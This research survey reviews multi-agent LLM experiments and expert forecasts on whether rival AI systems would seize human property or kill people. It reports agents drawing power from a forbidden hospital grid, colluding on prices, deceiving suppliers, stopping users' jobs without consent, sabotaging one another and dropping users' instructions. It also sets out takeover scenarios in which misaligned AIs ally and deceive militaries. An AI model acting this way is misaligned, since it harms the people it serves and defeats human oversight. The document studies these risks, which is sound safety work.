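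Five of the eight models never attacked, even though attacking would have helped an agent survive. It would have doubled its energy without losing anything, and nobody would have been left to retaliate. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, but in another test it walked into a lethal poison zone every time the prompt told it to fetch treasure on the other side. Its attacks are therefore weak evidence of a lasting drive to survive.

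The added sentence seems to have made GPT-4o much less violent, though with so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time. Other changes of wording mattered less; in preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" led to similar behaviour.

Assigning agents personality traits can also lead to violence. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave nine agents a little food and land and let them farm, trade or rob each other. The agents robbed each other at first but eventually made peace under a single ruler, much as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. But the prompts assigned each agent levels of aggressiveness and covetousness, so the early robberies mostly show that a language model can act out the traits it is given.

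### Taking from people and from weaker agents

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave agents the chance to take electricity from humans. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power a turn. An agent could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden.

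Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models, all of them now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never drew power from the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 60 percent of its turns when power was scarce, although an equal split of the battery would have kept all four agents alive. When every agent started with enough power to survive, it drew from the grid in 37 percent of its turns. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

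Some models will thus take more from people than they need, even after a plain warning. However, the humans in the simulation could not resist, retaliate or stop trading, so the agents had nothing to lose by taking extra power. The behavior was also easy to change. When the researchers added messages describing guilt after each theft and satisfaction after each kind act, Qwen's rate under scarcity fell from 60 to 13 percent.

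Scarcity also affects models differently. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs. When the experimenters halved the number of jobs, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small ones lasted to the end.

A powerful agent may also have a reason to leave a weaker one's resources alone if they grow back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) gave groups of equally powerful agents a renewable resource to share. All but the most capable models used it up, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Models have since done better in a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), where five of the six models reported in most detail kept the resource going for all 12 rounds in every run.

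Borah then made one of the four agents a king. The other three, the peasants, could each take up to $30 from a pool of $120, and the king could then take any amount of the rest. The remainder doubled before the next round, up to $120. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

A king would lose heavily by seizing everything at the start. If nobody takes anything, each agent earns 30 a round, or 360 over the 12-round game. A king that takes the entire pool in the first round earns 40, and the pool never recovers. If the peasants took nothing, the king would do best to take half the pool in each of the first 11 rounds, letting it grow back in full each time, and then take everything in the last round. It would earn 35 a round for 11 rounds and 40 in the last, for a total of 425.

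Many kings seized it early anyway. Borah ran each of 11 models five times in each version of the game. Adding a king cut the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds by 73 percent on average. GPT-5's games lasted fewer than four rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what the peasants had left and ruined the pool almost at once, although the model had answered every question correctly in a separate test on sustainable use. We therefore can't assume that an AI system will leave people alone whenever seizing their property would leave the system worse off.

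GPT-4o's pool survived in all five runs. Its kings took little until the final round, when they took a large share, which is closer to how a good planner would behave. Peasants under such a king would be safe only as long as the king expected more rounds. Salib and Goldstein's model of trade between humans and AIs has the same weakness.

Fear of punishment might restrain a king where self-interest did not, but present models don't respond to punishment as people do. When human groups can pay to punish members who contribute too little to a common fund, contributions rise. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible. The models were much more like people in their first contributions, which were close to the human level in eight of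 11 models. Such simulations are a poor guide to whether AIs would keep one another honest over a long relationship.

### Deals at a third party's expense

The experiment most like a partition is in Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. One model played the representatives of three groups, each told to get the best result for its group. One representative chose a plan to put to a vote, and if the vote failed, every group received a modest fallback payment.

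GPT-4.1 played each of 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests, twice under majority rule and twice under a rule requiring all three to agree. Every game included a plan that would have made all three groups better off. Under majority rule, the representatives passed 15 plans in 24 votes, and each plan left at least one group worse off than it would have been under the fallback. Under the unanimity rule, they passed only two plans, both of which benefited all three groups.

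Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The payments in one of them were as follows.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The second group voted no, so everyone received the fallback. The proposer ended with 41 but could have had 57 by offering a plan that helped all three. In all 60 games, the group that stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one only six times. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what picking plans at random would have achieved.

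The weaker group's veto protected it every time, but making reasonable requests did little for it. People who run power stations and chip factories have something like a veto over AI systems, and they would lose it once robots could do their jobs. The comparison is loose, because a majority in Ali's games could impose a loss without using force or fearing revenge. The representatives were also following orders to maximise their own group's payoff. The games do show that a model with such orders will readily exclude a third party, even when a deal that includes everyone is available.

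Agents can also divide up a market without discussing it. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two copies of a model run competing firms that sold the same two products. They tested six models over 50 rounds, gave the firms no way to communicate, and told them only to maximise long-run profit. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm withdrew from one product and never returned. Buyers got 27 percent less benefit than they would have under competition.

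The split held because breaking it risked losing more than it gained. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Under the experiment's formulas, each would earn about 1,440 a round if both sold both products, and 1,800 if each kept to its cheaper one. Entering the other firm's market would bring an extra 200 for one round, but if that restarted competition, it would cost about 360 in every later round. The agents still divided the products when the costs were 49 and 50, so even a difference of 1 was enough for them to settle on which firm kept which product.

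Newer models have colluded in some tests and not in others. In the pricing games described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* found that every model tested used a chat channel to form cartels in auctions with three buyers and three sellers.

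AI agents that agreed on a price did not always keep to it. The testing company Andon Labs has AI models run rival vending machines for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 and soon sold below it. Rival AI systems that agreed to divide human property would face the same temptation to break their agreement, though they might do so by taking more than their share.

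Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude in four contests, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But all three deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. An AI system can therefore take someone's property while trading with them. Futurism described an earlier contest in which Claude sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a steep markup. Even a willing trade may therefore leave the weaker party with very little.

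### Rivals sharing one resource

Dividing a resource among several AI agents can waste much of it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, normally running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a software project.

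A single agent did better than separate agents in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, one Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't. In the clinic setting, the gap was much smaller for some models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call.

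Much of the waste came from agents doing nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Appointing a leader to direct the others improved the results at every team size. Rival AI systems might lose much of the value of human factories if they tried to run them jointly, but agreeing on who was in charge could recover a good part of it.

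To get computing resources, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a better overall result does not show that everyone's property was safe.

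Anthropic also studied agents whose goals could not all be met. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. It ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, the copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended with one copy locking out the others or never ended. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out its rivals and then let them back in.

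If later systems are as good at making peace as these agents, rivalry alone will not keep them from agreeing to divide what people own. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without giving the users a say. In many other truces, though, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide, which misaligned systems would have much less reason to do.

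## Expert estimates and scenarios of what rivals would do

Nobody can experiment on AI systems strong enough to take what people own, so forecasts of their behavior rest on argument and guesswork. Some forecasters start by estimating how much an AI would give up by leaving people alive. That loss seems tiny for one AI in sole control, but it could be billions of times larger for rivals racing each other.

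### The price of a delay

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources by killing humanity. He bases this mostly on the time the AI would save by not keeping Earth liveable. He guesses that this would be closer to a month than a year, and that views like MIRI's would imply only hours or days.

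Even a month has a price, because the universe is expanding. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and anything further is already out of reach. That limit shrinks by about one light-year a year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the reachable universe that an AI loses in a year's delay is about

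3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. This assumes that its ships would travel at nearly the speed of light. The region contains at least 10²¹ stars.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 500 million |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 15 billion |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 180 billion |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 550 billion |

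Christiano's range therefore corresponds to a delay of somewhere between two days and five and a half years.

Soares uses the same reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* to argue that an AI would burn the biosphere. The extra energy would speed up its expansion, letting it reach some galaxies that would otherwise escape. If its industry already captured all the sunlight reaching Earth, burning the biosphere would save it little more than a day, which amounts to just over half a trillionth of everything it could reach. So Soares and Christiano could agree on the size of the gain and still disagree about whether an AI would pass it up.

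In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates that sheltering people would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually be able to reach. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move everyone into them and finish expanding. It would pause only if pollution or heat would otherwise kill people during the move.

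Once people were in shelters, treating them well would take almost no additional resources. If the AI gave humanity its own star a few decades later, it would lose one star, compared with about 15 billion from the month's delay. Greenblatt first thought an AI could save much more by scanning people's brains and keeping them only as computer simulations, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. He later decided that rounding people up for scanning would take about as long as rounding them up for shelters.

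Keeping Earth itself in good condition would require AI systems to give up more. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. A reader suspected that leaving Earth's materials alone and starting from the Moon and then Mercury would be a much bigger sacrifice.

Judging by the figures for solar panels, Greenblatt seems about right if machines multiply quickly. After covering all the barren land, an AI economy could grow by another 1.7 doublings if it also took the farmland. Sparing the farmland would therefore set it back by 1.7 years if it doubled every year, even if factories in space were not ready to take over. With the eight-year doubling time of today's robotic arms, the delay would be about 14 years, and the AI economy would lose roughly 2.5 billionths of the total.

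### Fractions and stars

A month's delay would lose an AI a tiny fraction of the universe but an enormous number of stars, and it isn't obvious whether the AI would care about the fraction or the number. One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, 8 billion lives are worth 8 million stars. It would give up the solar system to save them, but would accept a delay of only about 23 minutes.

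Greenblatt replies that he has a different kind of caring in mind, where an AI would spend a billionth of its resources on people even after learning how rich it was. People often behave like this. He thinks that even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

A critic thought a superintelligence was unlikely to share this habit, because ignoring such large numbers would make it worse at many other things. That seems too strong, since an AI could reason well about large numbers and still refuse to kill people for a large gain. But the objection does reveal a gap in the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. That argument helps only if the AI thinks of what it gives up as a fraction rather than as an absolute amount.

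### When waiting is expensive

Greenblatt lists several circumstances in which an AI's faint wish to keep people alive would not be enough, the simplest being impatience. If an AI discounts the future by even 1 percent a year, a month's delay loses it about 0.08 percent of everything it values, some 55 million times the loss from galaxies slipping out of reach in that month. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year is enough to reach one part in a million. He adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal from humans, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won.

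An AI might also have a faint preference for sparing people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at acting on such preferences. A mining company may want a rare beetle to survive, but if saving it takes a separate plan and team, nobody does it. Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely for AIs running a huge industrial expansion, because they might handle small side projects better than people do.

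For rival AI systems, the most important exception is a massive industrial race in which they can't coordinate. Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much a system would lose by pausing in such a race, but we can do so with a simple model.

Suppose rivals A and B have equal industries that double every *T* months, and A stops building for *d* months while it moves people to safety. A's industry stays the same size during the pause, while B's grows by a factor of 2^(d/T). After that they grow at the same rate again, so the ratio between them never changes. A's share of the total falls from one half to

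1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

| Doubling time | A pauses for 1 month | For 3 months | For 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 48.6% | 45.7% | 33.3% |
| 6 months | 47.1% | 41.4% | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 44.2% | 33.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.02% |

If the industries double every year, pausing for a month leaves A with 2.9 percent less than it would otherwise have had. That loss is about two billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from the same pause. If the industries double every month, A loses a third. Both losses are far larger than an AI would accept if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people.

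The model assumes that A stops completely, that neither AI runs out of places to build, and that B doesn't use its lead to attack. Its most doubtful assumption is that the two will eventually divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries. If they had already agreed on borders, each would eventually fill its own territory, so the pause would delay A without reducing its share. But if whoever reached a galaxy first could keep it, B might get nearly everything with a month's lead.

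If both AIs agreed to pause, neither would lose share. Neither industry would grow during the month, so each AI would still have half afterwards and would lose only the 15 parts in a trillion that a lone AI would lose from the same delay. Two AIs that cared very slightly about people would both prefer this to racing. But either could cheat. With a doubling time of one month, an AI that kept building while its rival paused would raise its share from 50 to 66.7 percent. Like a treaty to divide human property, the pause would therefore depend on whether the rivals could verify each other's compliance.

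A might also be able to protect people without pausing its growth. Suppose the two AIs split the 700 terawatts from panels on all the world's barren land, so that each has 350. Feeding 8 billion people from electricity, at 1 kilowatt each, would take 8 terawatts, or 2.3 percent of A's power. That 8 terawatts would stay the same while A's industry kept growing, so A would end up only 2.3 percent smaller than B, with a share of 49.4 percent. This loss doesn't depend on how fast the industries double, unlike the loss from a pause.

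The calculation leaves out the cost of building the shelters, which could be large. But it suggests that a race is most dangerous to people if protecting them means shutting down factories. If an AI can build shelters before its industry has made Earth too hot or polluted, even a fairly close race would not necessarily kill everyone.

### Forecasts of how many people would die

Greenblatt's forecast assumes a takeover, so the people in it have already lost control of their property. He guesses that about 50 percent of the people then alive would die on average, and that humanity would have a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Christiano is about as pessimistic, and puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent.

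Greenblatt adds up three causes of death:

| Cause | Number of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

The figure for industrial expansion depends on how much AIs would lose by delaying it. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for reasons such as impatience or a race. Together these give people about a 70 percent chance of being safe from expansion. He raises this to about 75 percent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, or might care enough to give up more than a thousandth of their resources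 to keep people alive.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that an average of about 35 percent of people would die. That adds another 26 percentage points, which brings the expected share of people who die to roughly 50 percent.

Greenblatt bases the 85 percent partly on AIs being slightly kind, but more on the idea that somebody else might give them something in return for sparing us. That could be an alien civilisation the AIs met later. It could also be one they would never meet, if each side could work out what the other wanted and acted on it, expecting the other to do the same. Philosophers call this second kind of exchange acausal trade.

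This is the weakest part of the estimate. Sceptical readers pointed out that distant buyers might want many things, such as a pristine copy of humanity in storage or a pleasant zoo, and that few of these would let people live as they chose. Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. In the discussion on Redwood Research's post, he gives a 35 percent chance that rapid expansion would kill more than half of humanity and a 25 percent chance of something like extinction.

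The forecast also isn't much help in predicting what rivals in particular would do, because a race is only one of the reasons behind the 20 percent. Suppose we knew that the AIs would race and could not agree to pause, and that protecting people required a pause. Small motives would then be useless, because even an AI that valued people at a thousandth of its resources would not accept the 2.9 percent loss from a one-month pause. Greenblatt gives only about a 30 percent chance of strong motives, so on his figures the chance that expansion would kill a high fraction of people would rise from 25 percent to at least 70 percent.

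Rivalry could also make the takeover itself deadlier. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. One reader worried that each AI would rush to seize power before the others, and might provoke a nuclear war to do it. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

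He also observes that human coups usually kill few people, but this is only slightly reassuring, since coup leaders generally want a population to rule. His better point is that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while, especially if it had strong rivals.

John Clark Levin, who wrote a reply to Greenblatt, expects that superintelligence will kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His forecast covers futures with and without a takeover:

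| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence kills less than 1% of people | 63% |
| It kills between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

If AIs take over, Levin expects 89 percent of people to die. We get that figure, (29 + 4) / 37, if we count only the last two outcomes as takeovers and assume that half of humanity dies in the middle one. He therefore seems to expect almost no takeovers in which AIs dispossess people but nearly everyone survives, an outcome that is common in Greenblatt's forecast.

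Levin argues mainly that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would attack the AI with everything they had. Either they would defeat it before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths can jump suddenly. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers.

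The comparison with aircraft is weak because an AI, unlike a crashing plane, can decide to stop partway, such as after taking a country's power stations and disarming its people. Human conquerors often stopped at that point, though many of them needed the survivors' labour. The argument about resistance is stronger, and it counts against a peaceful division of human property. Two AIs that took over the world's farmland would face billions of desperate people, and if the AIs had only a faint preference for sparing them, they might abandon it during the fighting.

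Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. Today's models often defy people when they lapse into confused or malicious personas, and he expects some of that to persist. An AI in such a state might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so. If he is right, estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity would not predict how such an AI behaved.

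### Two bargains between AI systems

The AI Futures Project has written two scenarios in which rival AIs settle their differences with a deal. People lose everything in one and keep Earth in the other.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AI systems start bargaining in early 2028. The Chinese system realises that its more capable rival is quietly gathering power, because it would do the same if it could. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

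Consensus-1, the joint successor that replaces both AIs in 2029, is officially meant to serve both nations. The replacement is gradual, which makes it hard for either AI to cheat. If one backed out when 30 percent of its chips were already running Consensus-1, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

Consensus-1 has no rival and waits until it is sure of winning. In early 2030, once its factories have filled the special zones, it moves into human areas, and governments it already controls let it in.

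Those dates assume extremely fast growth. Suppose AI systems were using ten times as much power in mid-2028 as data centres used in 2025. Their power use would need to double about ten more times before solar panels covered the world's barren land. To reach that point by early 2030, it would have to double about every eight weeks. *AI 2027* allows for doubling times of a few weeks eventually, but its robot economy starts out doubling in about a year. At that pace, the barren land alone would last until the late 2030s. The special zones could fill up much sooner because governments decide how big they are.

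*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* ends with a bargain among three AIs. Agent-4, which escaped from an American company, and Deep-2, a Chinese company's system, are misaligned. They had already allied by mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that neither could seize power without the other. Elara-3 is loyal to its American developers and has most of the computing power behind it.

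In December 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell Elara-3 that they have conventional and biological weapons and are prepared to use them. They offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 in return for three-quarters of space, with 50 percent going to Deep-2 and 25 percent to Agent-4. Deep-2 gets the larger share because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any government hosting Agent-4.

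The deal gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 75 percent of space. They had a 10 percent chance of taking over by force, so a war would have won them only 10 percent on average. Elara-3 could have expected up to 90 percent from a war, if it would have won whenever they lost. It accepts 25 percent partly to avoid the deaths and partly because, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

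Earth's safety in this story therefore depends on an AI that is willing to give something up for it. Elara-3's concern for people also makes the threat work, since an indifferent AI would not give up two-thirds of the universe to prevent human deaths. If Elara-3 had been indifferent, all three might still have avoided a war, but none would have had a reason to ask for Earth on people's behalf.

In this scenario, the AIs also design a successor called Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips to enforce the deal. Making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI computing and watch for hidden data centres, which they hope hold less than 5 percent of the total. Consensus-1 then limits how fast AI develops, and humans and AIs move into space over the following decades.

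| | *AI 2027*, race ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in the final bargain | Two, both misaligned | Three, one of them loyal to its developers |
| Who bargains for humans | Nobody | Elara-3, which tells the White House |
| Likely winner of a war with humans | The AIs | Elara-3 and the United States |
| Whose interests Consensus-1 serves | Those of the two misaligned AIs | Those of all three AIs |
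| Pace of expansion | Available sites full by early 2030 | A speed limit, then decades of settling space |
| Earth | The AIs take it | Humans keep it |

The misaligned AIs' goals explain less of the difference than we might expect. Agent-4 appears in both scenarios, but in *AI 2027* its successors cover the Earth with laboratories and data centres that suit its tastes, while in the later scenario it cares little for Earth. The later scenario lists several changes, such as closer competition between companies and slightly easier alignment, but doesn't mention a new attitude to Earth among them.

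The condition for taking may explain Agent-4's lack of interest in Earth. Consensus-1 can seize human land in 2030 with almost no loss to itself, because nobody is left who could stop it. Agent-4 would have to fight Elara-3 for the same land, and it can have a quarter of space without a fight. If so, Agent-4 lacks interest in Earth partly because Earth is well defended, and that might change if Elara-3 became weaker.

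The speed limit also helps. Like the agreement for both sides to pause in the race calculation, it slows everyone, so Agent-4 loses none of its share by leaving Earth's land and energy alone. The division of space has a similar effect, since an AI with a guaranteed quarter doesn't need to hurry to claim it. All of this depends on Consensus-1 being trustworthy, and the three AIs are only fairly certain that they have given it the right goals.

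Neither scenario is strong evidence of how likely its ending is. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the same organisation produced both scenarios, and they share assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The later scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He writes that the deal could easily have failed and led to a world war, and that he had it succeed largely because that was easier to model.

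Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, finds the later story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because sudden grand treaties happen quite often in the group's exercises. His team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss in their summary of an interview with him. *Plan A* proposes replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. The companies and governments building AI would then have to agree to slow down together before superhuman systems existed to negotiate for them.
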